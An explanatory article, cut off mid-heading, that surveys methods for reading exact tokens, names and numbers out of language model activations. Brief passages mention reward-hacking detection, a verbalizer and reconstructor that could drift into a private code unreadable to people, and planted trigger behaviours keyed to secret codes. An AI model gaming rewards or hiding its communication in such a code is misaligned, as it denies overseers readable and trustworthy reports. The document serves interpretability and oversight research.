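# Recovering exact tokens and numbers from language model activations with natural-language explanations

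## How activations are turned into text

A large language model converts text into numbers, computes with them, and converts the result back into text. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They encode what the model has computed about a passage so far, such as its language, its topic and what is likely to come next, but people can't read this information directly from the numbers. In the last few years, several groups have trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in ordinary prose.

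The descriptions usually get the theme of a passage right but often get names, quotations, digits and dates wrong. Thematic content is the topic, genre, tone, language or other broad category of a text, such as "Korean court history". Exact content, such as "1519", is right only if it matches character for character. A description can miss the year because the activation never held it or because the method failed to recover it. Whether a method recovers a year that the activation holds depends a good deal on what its training rewarded, and training rewards differ more between methods than the similar-looking outputs suggest.

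### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, a few digits or punctuation marks. A token that is only part of a word is called a subword fragment. For example, "Joseon", the name of a Korean dynasty, can split into the fragments "Jos" and "eon".

For each token the model looks up a vector, i.e. a list of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors in order. At each position a layer computes an output from the vectors at that position and at earlier ones, and adds the output to the running vector:

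new vector = old vector + output of the layer

The running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez et al., 2026) uses activations from layer 42 of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, which consist of 5,120 numbers each. A 500-token passage has 500 such vectors at that layer. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the activation at the 300th token can depend only on the first 300 tokens. It contains whatever information about the 12th token the layers copied to its position. A reader, meaning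 any model trained or prompted to turn an activation into text, often gets just this one vector and not the passage.

### Readers that need no training

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020, is the simplest way to get text out of an activation. It multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranked list of tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this method and its later, trained variants can only output a weighting over a fixed vocabulary. The output consists of exact tokens, but these are candidates for the next token and may not appear in the passage. A list of tokens also cannot express a statement such as "the speaker is quoting a decree".

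Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, turn activations into whole sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes both as inserting an activation into a running model, either in place of a token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token) or at a middle layer. The surrounding prompt is a request for an explanation, and the model continues the text as though the inserted activation were a word.

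Models that have not been trained to read activations do poorly when given them as input. When Karvonen and colleagues asked such models yes/no questions about activations, the answers were close to chance, though they suspect that the prompt format explains this more than any real inability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained copy of the target model wrote nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a token embedding, a kind of input it had never received before.

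### Activation oracles

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt replaced improvised prompting with training. They collected a model's activations on synthetic conversations in which an assistant follows a system prompt (standing instructions, such as to talk like a pirate). They then fine-tuned a model to answer questions about these activations, a task they named LatentQA. A typical question is about the assistant's tone, and a typical answer is "Formal and professional".

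Karvonen and colleagues widened this into a general-purpose reader, the activation oracle, which answers questions in plain language about whatever activations it receives. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a film review is positive. She runs the target model on the review and saves three activations from layer 18. She then writes a prompt for the oracle that states the layer number, contains three placeholder tokens (the released oracles use question marks) and ends with her question. While the oracle processes the prompt, the software adds one saved activation at each placeholder, just after the oracle's second layer:

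h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's vector at the placeholder, v is the saved activation, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula divides v by its length, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length. The oracle then generates text as any language model does.

The best way to inject an activation probably depends on the model and the training set-up. Pan and colleagues overwrote the placeholder's vector. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this at the oracle's second layer, the length of the activations grew about 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to adding the activation to the placeholder's vector instead. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that on the small open model Qwen3-8B, every run that overwrote the token embedding did significantly worse, though they made no formal comparison.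 But the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues built for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 overwrites the vector, as do the natural language autoencoders described below.

The standard oracle learns from about one million examples of three kinds. The appendix to *Activation Oracles* gives the counts:

- 64,000 questions about system prompts, from the LatentQA data.
- 336,000 yes/no questions, 48,000 from each of seven existing datasets. They cover sentiment, verb tense, the truth of a statement, named entities and the like.
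- 600,000 context-prediction tasks, in which the oracle has to produce the tokens that came before or after the activation.

Context prediction needs no human labels, because the tokens to predict come from the text itself. Half of the text comes from web pages and half from chat logs. Half of the examples supply one activation, and the rest supply a run of neighbouring ones. The oracle predicts 1 to 20 tokens according to the paper's main text, but 1 to 50 according to its appendix. These tokens never overlap with the tokens that supplied the activations. This prevents a trivial solution, but it also means that context prediction doesn't train the oracle to name the token an activation was taken from.

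All three kinds of example use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The oracle assigns a probability to each token of the correct answer, and the loss on that token is the negative logarithm of its probability. A correct token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The answers in the data determine what this loss rewards. The answer to a yes/no question is one word, and the answer to a question about a system prompt is a thematic phrase like "Formal and professional". For context prediction, the answer is the source text, so each digit and each fragment of a name has its own term in the loss. By number of examples, 60% of an oracle's training therefore rewards exact content.

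This training has a side effect called text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the nearby text from the activation and then answers from that text, as any model given the passage could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* traces many apparent successes of oracles to text inversion, which it attributes to the large share of token prediction in the training mix. Text inversion is a nuisance for someone studying a model's hidden reasoning, but it is the goal for someone who wants to recover the exact words.

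Token prediction also seems to help with other questions. Karvonen and colleagues trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each. One was trained only on system-prompt and yes/no questions, while 60% of the other's examples were context prediction. The oracle with context prediction scored better on most tests, even though it was trained on far fewer questions. Changing the training data can also improve results on one test and worsen them on others. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) kept a later oracle recipe fixed and substituted its own training data. Detection of reward hacking (a model gaming the measure used to score its work) rose from 0.808 to 0.950, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but results on the other four tests got worse.

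Fraser-Taliente and colleagues isolated the token-prediction part and called it PastLens. A PastLens model receives one activation and is trained to reproduce the preceding N tokens, where N is a random number between 1 and 50. They trained such models on 16,000 to 3,000,000 sequences and then fine-tuned them on the LatentQA questions. The resulting models often performed as well as an oracle that started from a natural language autoencoder, which takes far more compute to train. However, the models trained on two or three million sequences went wrong on one test, which concerned hints in a model's written reasoning. Instead of answering the question, they tried to reproduce the preceding tokens. Fine-tuning had evidently not removed the behavior that the earlier training rewarded.

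### Natural language autoencoders

Training an activation oracle requires known answers. The text supplies them for context prediction, but no dataset lists what an activation "means". A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need such a dataset. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. A second model, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. If the predicted vector is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it.

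Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start the verbalizer and the reconstructor as copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector and contains one special token. They replace that token's embedding with the activation, scaled by a constant. The verbalizer then describes the activation in fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description inside a short fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its vector at the last token into the reconstruction. For the three Claude models in the study, the activations came from a layer two-thirds of the way up.

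Training begins with a warm start, because without one the verbalizer outputs gibberish. The procedure takes snippets of mostly web-like text, cuts each off at a random point and stores the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then writes a summary of each snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

The prompt for these summaries sets the form of all later descriptions. It asks Claude for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, with the most important first, in at most 150 to 200 words. The last feature must describe the very end of the text. Claude may also quote from the text: "Feel free to include specific - and relevant - textual examples inline."

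One training snippet ends mid-word, at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary of it mentions the formal style of a chronicle, dates a series of arrests to November 15, 1519, quotes two section headings, and ends with the remark that "Jos[eon Dynasty]" must be completed before anything else can follow. Claude could see the text when it wrote this, but the verbalizer has to produce the same summary from one vector, which pushes it to write dates and quotations whether or not the vector contains them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

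After the warm start, reinforcement learning takes over and the summaries drop out. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of activations from a large body of text.
2. Sample descriptions of each activation from the verbalizer. In the versions for open models, it writes a group of them per activation.
3. Pass each description through the reconstructor and measure how far the result is from the activation.
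4. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression, so that its output moves closer to the activation. In parallel, adjust the verbalizer so that descriptions with a smaller error become more likely.

The measure of distance is the squared error. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

over activations and descriptions, and the verbalizer's reward is in essence the same quantity with a minus sign. Before any of this, the procedure scales every activation to length 1.

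Raw squared error is hard to interpret, and researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE) instead:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean of all activations. A reconstructor that ignored its input and always returned the mean would score 0. A perfect one would score 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of what the constant guess would leave. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reach 0.6 to 0.8, with FVE growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B the climb from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

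A description can lower the squared error without being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a code that only they can interpret. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while the FVE went up. The warm start helps prevent this, as does the KL penalty, a second term in the verbalizer's reward. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move further from those of a reference model. This keeps the prose fluent but doesn't ensure that it is accurate, since a fluent sentence with the wrong year is about as probable as one with the right year.

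The opposite shortcut would be to copy out the source text, from which the reconstructor could easily rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that their NLAs sometimes quote sentences from the passage verbatim, but the descriptions are not mostly quotation. The NLAs cannot copy a whole passage because the training passages are longer than the descriptions are allowed to be. The researchers suspect that, within this limit, other information about the model's processing helps the reconstruction more than quotation does, but they add that stronger optimisation could still lead to more copying.

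Anyone can query the NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on a public website. Lin and Chanin (2026), who announced the site in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, note that these NLAs happen to write three paragraphs. The first two cover the wider context and the last covers the token itself, so the last paragraph seems the natural place to look for exact content.

Chalnev independently arrived at almost the same design in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, which uses Qwen3-8B, a description of up to 128 tokens, and a KL penalty against the original model. The reward is the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. For vectors of length 1, the squared error equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank descriptions in the same order. But cosine and FVE values are not directly comparable. Chalnev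 reports a cosine of around 0.8, which for vectors of length 1 means a squared error of about 0.4 and an FVE of at most 0.6.

The warm start is the more important difference. Chalnev first trained the verbalizer on about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and token prediction, with no summaries. Its descriptions were mostly guesses at the text around the activation. Chalnev gives two reasons. First, the reconstructor is a fine-tuned copy of the model that produced the activation, so text resembling the original passage tends to put it in a similar state. Second, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for getting better at what it already does, whether that is guessing text or writing descriptions. If this is right, part of the difference in how readers treat exact wording comes from the supervised data, before any reconstruction reward applies.

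### Activation inverters and MAEMs

The last family of methods generates example text instead of descriptions. Activation inverters are models trained to recover the source passage from an activation. De Schamphelaere and colleagues cite InversionView, by Huang and colleagues (2024), as one such method. Its users draw many samples for one activation and compare them. The activation probably contains only the information that stays constant across the samples.

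De Schamphelaere and colleagues build on this with a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). It takes any direction in the residual stream, whether or not it is an activation, and writes a text intended to make the original model produce a vector pointing the same way. It uses the injection formula from activation oracles.

Training again has two stages. In the supervised stage, the MAEM trains on eight million pairs of a vector and a text. In half of them, the vector is an activation from a web page and the text is the 8 to 64 tokens leading up to it, so the task is token prediction, much as in PastLens. The other half use directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate tool that breaks activations into recurring components from a large dictionary. Each direction is paired with passages in which its component is strongly present.

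In the reinforcement-learning stage the source text no longer counts. The MAEM writes a text x, a frozen copy of the original model reads it, and the score is

s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

where v is the given direction and h_t(x) is the activation at token t of the new text. During training only the last 16 tokens are eligible. There is no KL penalty, only a small charge for length.

A MAEM has the advantage that its score comes from the original model, so anyone can check it by running the text through that model. An NLA's reward comes from a reconstructor that is itself being trained, and a verbalizer could learn to exploit the reconstructor's quirks. De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that degenerate text could still score well, and that they have not tested how far one can push the objective before the text degrades. In their comparison on held-out activations, a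 single MAEM text reached an average cosine similarity of 0.76 (after subtracting the mean activation), against 0.57 for a single output of an NLA for the same model and 0.57 for the best match in ten million tokens of web text. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the NLA, which was not trained to produce descriptions that have this effect on the original model.

A high cosine similarity means that the new text produces nearly the same activation as the original, but the two texts can still differ. Two passages with different names may well produce similar activations, and the reward is then about the same for either one.

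### What each reward pays for

| Reader | Takes in | Puts out | What training rewards | What a verbatim copy of the source would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One activation | Ranked tokens | No training | – |
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | An activation and a prompt | Free text | No training | – |
| Activation oracle, question tasks | Activations and a question | Short answer | Probability of the reference answer | Nothing, unless the answer happens to quote the source |
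| Context prediction, PastLens, activation inverters | One or more activations | Text around the activation | Probability of each token of the source | The full reward, token by token |
| NLA, reinforcement learning | One activation | Description in prose | Small squared error after reconstruction | As much as it helps the reconstructor |
| MAEM, reinforcement learning | One direction | Example text | Cosine similarity in the original model | A high reward, but so would any text that lands close by |

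If a passage contains the year 1519, token prediction directly penalizes a reader that puts its probability on 1520, because the year is one of the tokens the reader is scored on. The reader can still get the year wrong. If the activation holds no trace of it, the best the reader can do is spread its probability over years that would be plausible in such a passage, and a date sampled from that distribution will look confident but usually be wrong. But if the activation holds even a faint trace of the year, token prediction rewards the reader for learning to use it.

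Training by reconstruction uses no labeled correct answers. The verbalizer of an NLA is rewarded for giving the right year only if writing "1519" in the description brings the reconstructed vector closer to the original than writing "1520" would. The same holds for a MAEM, except that the original model takes the place of the reconstructor, so the reward can be no more sensitive to the year than the model's own activations are. An NLA's reward also depends on what the reconstructor has learned. If it has not learned to turn the two years into different vectors, both descriptions get the same reward, even where the original activation differs clearly between the two years.

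## What an activation keeps of exact tokens and word fragments

Suppose a model has just read "the Annals of the Joseon", with the name as two tokens, "Jos" and "eon". A researcher saves the activation at "eon" and wants to know whether it contains "Jos". The answer depends on what "contains" means, and researchers use the word for at least four different claims:

- The vector determines the text. No other passage would have produced exactly this vector, so in principle it identifies "Jos".
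- A trained decoder can extract the token. Some model that has learned from many pairs of vectors and texts writes "Jos" when it receives this vector.
- A simple probe can read the token. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict one property from an activation. A linear probe for the previous token computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and "Jos" gets the highest sum.
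- The model uses the token. Altering whatever part of the vector carries "Jos" changes what the model writes.

Any of these can be true while another is false. The vector at "eon" almost certainly determines "Jos". After about the first ten layers, "Jos" will probably be hard to recover from that vector with a linear probe, but the model can often write out a whole name from a vector like this.

### Different prompts give different vectors

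Many components of a language model discard information. Normalization, for example, turns many different vectors into the same one. It would be natural to conclude that two prompts can end up with the same activation, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this practically never happens. Write r(s; θ) for the final activation at the last token of a prompt s, in a model with parameters θ. The theorem covers the standard design of language model, in which information flows only forwards. The parameters start at random values and go through any finite number of ordinary training steps. Then, with probability one,

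s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the maximum length. A function with this property is injective.

The proof compares two prompts at a time. Take "Joseon" and "Odeon", and suppose that both end in the token "eon". Let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between their vectors. All the model's components are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so h is too. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw of parameters has no chance of landing in it. To rule out "zero everywhere", one needs a single choice of parameters that separates the two prompts. Such a choice is easy to construct: let one attention head copy information from the place where the prompts first differ, here "Jos" or "Od", to the last position. Training doesn't spoil the result, because a gradient step can stretch and bend the space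 of parameters but can't flatten a solid region of it onto the thin set.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models, counting two activations as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. For two smaller models, they then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

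The theorem guarantees that the distance isn't zero but gives no minimum size for it. It also assumes that the numbers in a vector are infinitely precise. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a vector. This hardly matters for ordinary text, because nearly all prompts of that length are random strings of tokens, but the "lossless" claim applies to an idealized model with infinitely precise numbers.

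*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) offers a more useful definition here, counting a model as invertible if someone can find the inverse function in practice. Under the strict definition, a function must be one-to-one and reach every possible output. The layers of a language model fail this test when their inputs can be arbitrary vectors, but all language models pass it when the inputs are restricted to real text.

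### What exact inversion needs

Nikolaou and colleagues found an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt's tokens from activations, but it solves an easier problem than a reader faces. SipIt needs a working copy of the model and the activations at every position of one layer. Suppose it has already recovered "the Annals of the". It appends a candidate token, runs the model, and compares the resulting activation with the saved one at that position. If the two match within a small tolerance, it keeps the token and moves to the next position. If not, it tries another candidate, using gradients to choose which to try first. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V trials, where V is the vocabulary size.

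On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. Trying the candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. SipIt was just as accurate on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, where it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

In the Joseon example, SipIt recovers "Jos" from the activation at "Jos", where that token is the only unknown, and never has to recover it from the activation at "eon". A reader that receives only the vector at "eon" can't check a guess at "Jos" separately, so it would have to guess the whole prompt at once. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion prompts of two tokens and about 10^90 prompts of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge the difference. Their theorem implies that exact recovery from the final vector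 alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

Nikolaou and colleagues nonetheless conclude that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". This is right if "information" means that the vector determines the text. But the product of two large primes also determines both primes, and finding them can still be infeasible. Trained readers go from vector to text in a single attempt, without searching, so they can only use differences between vectors that are large and regular enough to learn from examples.

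### What probes find at the end of a name

Linear probes are a much stricter test. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using 428,000 tokens of varied text. Each probe takes one activation and predicts the token at a fixed offset: the current token, the next one, or one of the three before it.

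Feucht and colleagues found that at the last token of a name, the accuracy of their probes drops sharply in the early layers, both for the previous tokens and for the current token itself. They call this effect token erasure. On the project's web page, they put the drop at around layer 10 in a model with 32 layers. They had expected the last token to carry the tokens before it as well, so that a probe could read "Star" from the activation at "Wars", because earlier research had found that information about a name collects at its last token. Information about the Space Needle, for instance, is mostly at the final fragment, "le".

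The drop seems to occur when a unit of several tokens is completed. Depth alone doesn't explain it, because on ordinary text the probes lose the current and previous tokens gradually. The drop is also much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name, and when a name is a single token, the probes can still read the token before it with nearly 100% accuracy. Feucht and colleagues found the same pattern at the last token of ordinary multi-token words, using more than 80,000 from Wikipedia. If "Joseon" behaves like the names in the study, a probe at "eon" could read "Jos" in the first few layers but would do much worse by layer 10.

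Feucht and colleagues also turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens:

ψ = (sum of drops inside the sequence − sum of drops outside it) / (1 + 2n)

A "drop" is the probability the probe gives the correct token at layer 1 minus the probability it gives that token at layer 9. The sum covers the last token and, from each position in the sequence, the two tokens before that position. Some of these tokens lie outside the sequence, and their drops count against the score. A four-token name has six terms inside it and three outside. It would score 6/9, or 0.67, if the probes' probabilities fell from 1 to 0 for every token inside the name and didn't change for those outside. "North Dakota", four tokens in Llama-2-7b, averages 0.60 over ten occurrences in Wikipedia articles.

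However, that is one of the highest scores on the list. When Feucht and colleagues used the score to pick out units in running text, they identified fewer than 2% of the multi-token words and names. The drop is sharp on average, but its strength varies a good deal from word to word.

"Erasure" also overstates the evidence. The probes are linear and trained on general text, so a token could remain in the vector in a form they can't detect. The injectivity theorem implies that the vectors for "Joseon" and "Odeon" still differ. The study covers only two Llama models and entities that those models have learned. Its tests on names from Wikipedia also leave out dates, amounts and other numbers, because Llama-2-7b splits these into single digits and may process them differently.

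### How fragments join into a word

The fragments are most likely lost because a representation of the whole word replaces them. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Tokens to Words* using Llama2-7B, one of the two models in which Feucht and colleagues had found token erasure. They took the activation at the last token of a multi-token word and, as in Patchscopes, inserted it in place of the X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". A word counted as recovered only if the model wrote all its tokens in the right order. The model recovered up to 64% of words from activations in layers 5 to 7, and 77.4% from at least one layer.

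A vector can let the model spell a word even when a linear probe recovers the word's fragments poorly. Both findings make sense if the vector holds something like an entry number in a dictionary. The number contains no letters, but anyone with the same dictionary can look up the spelling. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so it has the same dictionary. It can get "Joseon" exactly right without any trace of "Jos" in the vector, if the model has an entry for Joseon.

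The model failed to reproduce the other 22.6% of words from any layer, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may have no entry. That figure is probably an upper limit on the share of missing entries, since the model might also fail because a middle-layer vector is an unfamiliar kind of input. Rare surnames and the names of small towns are the obvious candidates for missing entries, and a reader can't guess them from the topic.

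Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how the joining happens. They split single-token English words, so that the model received "poor" as "po" and "or", for example. If the joining works, the activation at "or" should end up close to the activation of the intact word. Near the top of the network, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error", split as "err" and "or".

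Both words end in "or", so the difference must come from the first fragment. To trace it, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, copying single components from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama2-7B, copying the second layer's attention output at the position of "or" moved the failed run an average of 53% of the way towards the successful run's word. In ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch had about an eighth of the effect.

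They then used pairs with the same first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", which both start with "fo". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward part, which works on each position separately, closed 53%. Attention evidently brings over a small signal that identifies the first fragment, and the feed-forward part combines that signal with the last fragment.

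Longer words need more layers. For words of two fragments, 80% of the gap closes by layer 2 (counting from zero). For words of six fragments, this takes until layer 6, and the fragments in between pass the signal along. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. The steps take one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which most current models use, and five to ten in older designs. In both cases, the fragments are joined well before the layers from which most readers take activations.

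The model can also fail to join fragments into a word. When it receives "advanced" as "advance" and "d", it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". An activation at such a "d" probably carries more information about words that begin with "d" than about "advanced".

Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward layers as retrieving a stored word, but Busigin and Pinter take their results as evidence against a discrete lookup. When they scaled the feed-forward output up and down, the quality of the result changed smoothly, with no threshold. The difference could matter for rare names. A lookup either finds the name or doesn't, whereas a gradual blend could produce something between several similar names, which a reader would then report as a near miss. This is speculation, because Busigin and Pinter studied only words with a token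 of their own. They consider it an open question whether names without one, such as "Joseon", go through the same process.

### Typos and spelling

A model that restores whole words from fragments can also restore them from misspellings, which is a problem for exact recovery. Kaplan and colleagues misspelled single-token words by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter. They then compared the activation at each word's last fragment with the model's token embeddings. In the best layers, the closest embedding was that of the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases, and 66% of the misspelled words matched the correct one in at least one layer. When they split words without adding a typo, more than 80% matched the original word at layer 15.

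If a document says "goverment", the activation at the end of the word may look much like the one for "government". A reader that reports "government" has then described the activation well but got the document's spelling wrong. This is harmless for most purposes, but not when the exact string matters, as with a password, a variable name or an unusual spelling of a surname.

Models can recover whole words from text split into single characters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-9B-It recovers most of the usual word tokens in its early layers, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct recovers some in its early layers and many more in its middle and late layers.

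All of this concerns the step from letters to words and doesn't show whether the activation for a whole word holds its letters. The repetition test comes closest, because the model there turns one vector back into the right fragments. But a fragment is usually several letters long, and a model can write the token "Jos" without any record that it consists of J, o and s.

### Distance and depth

Users of an activation reader mostly want information about text before the last word. *Rep2Text* (2025), by Zhao, He and colleagues, measures how much of that text a trained decoder can recover from a single activation. A small network, called the adapter, converts the activation at the last token of a passage into several artificial token embeddings. An ordinary language model then writes out the passage from these embeddings. Only the adapter is trained, on 640,000 Wikipedia snippets, with a loss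 close to the token-by-token loss of context prediction.

The main measure is ROUGE-1, which scores how many words two texts share, regardless of order, from 0 to 1. On 16-token passages, the scores range from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the models, so the decoder recovers about half of the words. It recovers fewer of the two-word sequences (0.25 to 0.42). A language model rated the match in topic at 0.86 to 0.92. When Zhao and colleagues paired activations with unrelated texts during training, performance collapsed, so the decoder isn't simply writing typical Wikipedia sentences.

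Recovery falls as the passage gets longer:

| Tokens in the passage | ROUGE-1, Llama-3.1-8B | ROUGE-1, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 0.60 | – |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 64 | about 0.36 | – |
| 128 | – | 0.30 |
| 256 | – | 0.30 |

The match in topic declines much more slowly and is still at least 0.68 for the longest passages. These scores are averages over whole passages, not measurements at each distance from the activation. The number of matching words rises from about 5 in a passage of 8 tokens to about 23 in one of 64, although many of these will be words like "the" and "of". The wording score is the same at 128 and 256 tokens, which suggests a floor, perhaps the overlap that any two texts on the same topic would have. If so, very little exact wording survives at those lengths.

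Methods that reconstruct text from activations recover names and numbers inconsistently, even in short passages. One test passage introduces the actor Phil LaMarr, born January 24, 1967. Rep2Text reproduced it almost word for word. From the same activation, an older method, Vec2Text, described David A. Smith, also an American actor and voice actor, born December 16, 1964. After 50 rounds of automatic correction, the name was still wrong and the birthday had changed to August 24. Rep2Text made the same kind of error elsewhere, changing a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards into one for the 80th. Its success with LaMarr may also be partly due to the decoder, which could have supplied his birthday from its training once it had the name.

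Scores like these are lower bounds on what an activation holds, because a better decoder might extract more. Zhao and colleagues found that every measure improved as they increased the training data from 10,000 to 640,000 snippets, though the last doubling added little. A larger decoder didn't reliably help. On activations from Mistral-7B, a 3-billion-parameter Llama decoder did about as well as a 72-billion-parameter Qwen decoder.

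Middle layers are usually best for recovering text. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery peaks around layers 10 to 15 of 32, with names and other entities peaking toward the later end of that range. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025) finds a similar pattern in the OPT models, where token information rises steeply from the first layer, peaks in the middle and then declines. The activation at the last token starts out as the embedding of that token alone, and attention needs some layers to bring in information from the earlier tokens, which would explain the rise. The decline probably happens because, near the output, the vector has to represent the next token instead of the previous ones. In RoBERTa-large, which is built to fill in gaps in a text rather than continue it, token information declines gradually from the first layer.

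The curve differs between models, so the trade-off in choosing a layer does too. In Gemma-7B, the best layer Zhao and colleagues tried was layer 26, close to the end of the network, and it gave the highest ROUGE-1 of all their models. The two-thirds depth that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose for their Claude models would be around layer 21 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the topic is probably still easy to recover but recovery of the exact wording has already passed its peak.

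### What the model does with exact tokens

A model may not use all the information that can be decoded from its activations. To find out whether it does, researchers interfere with the information and see whether the output changes. Kaplan and colleagues took country names that normally have a single token, split them into two fragments, and asked Llama2-7B for the capital. It answered correctly in 88% of cases. When they deleted the feed-forward outputs that carried the whole name, in about 5% of the layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random reduced it to 74%. The model evidently relies on the joined word. But the experiment gives no reason to think that it still relies on the fragments after joining them, since it doesn't need them to name a capital.

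To copy the word "Joseon", however, a model must first output "Jos". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) studies the attention heads that do the copying. These heads find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and carry over what came next. Some transfer exact tokens and others transfer meanings. When the researchers disabled 32 of the token-copying heads, the models began to paraphrase text and code that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

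These heads attend to earlier positions. To predict "Jos" again, the model can retrieve it from around the place where it first appeared, so there is little need for every later vector to hold a copy. This may largely explain why exact wording fades with distance while the topic, which affects almost every prediction, stays. The model can therefore have access to a full quotation even when the activation under study holds only its gist.

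Conversely, a reader can miss exact information that the model does use. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small add-ons to a model, each of which responds to a single direction in the residual stream and triggers a planted behavior. Some were trained to respond to one three-digit code, such as 864. These responded to 95.3% of new prompts with the right code, 0.1% of prompts with other codes, and 4.5% of prompts with deliberately similar codes, so their directions were clearly specific to the code. Yet when the MAEM received these directions, none of its texts named the code. For add-ons that respond to a word such as "violin", 69% of its texts named the trigger when the more favorable of the direction's two signs was chosen, and 35% did without that choice. The MAEM had never trained on either kind of direction, so lack of training alone doesn't explain why it did much worse on codes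 than on words.

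## How numbers and dates are represented

The MAEM identified many trigger words but no three-digit codes. This could be because a model can learn a representation of a whole word as common as "violin", but most numbers are too rare for that, so the model has to build them from their digits. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, determines which token each digit is in.

### How tokenizers split numbers

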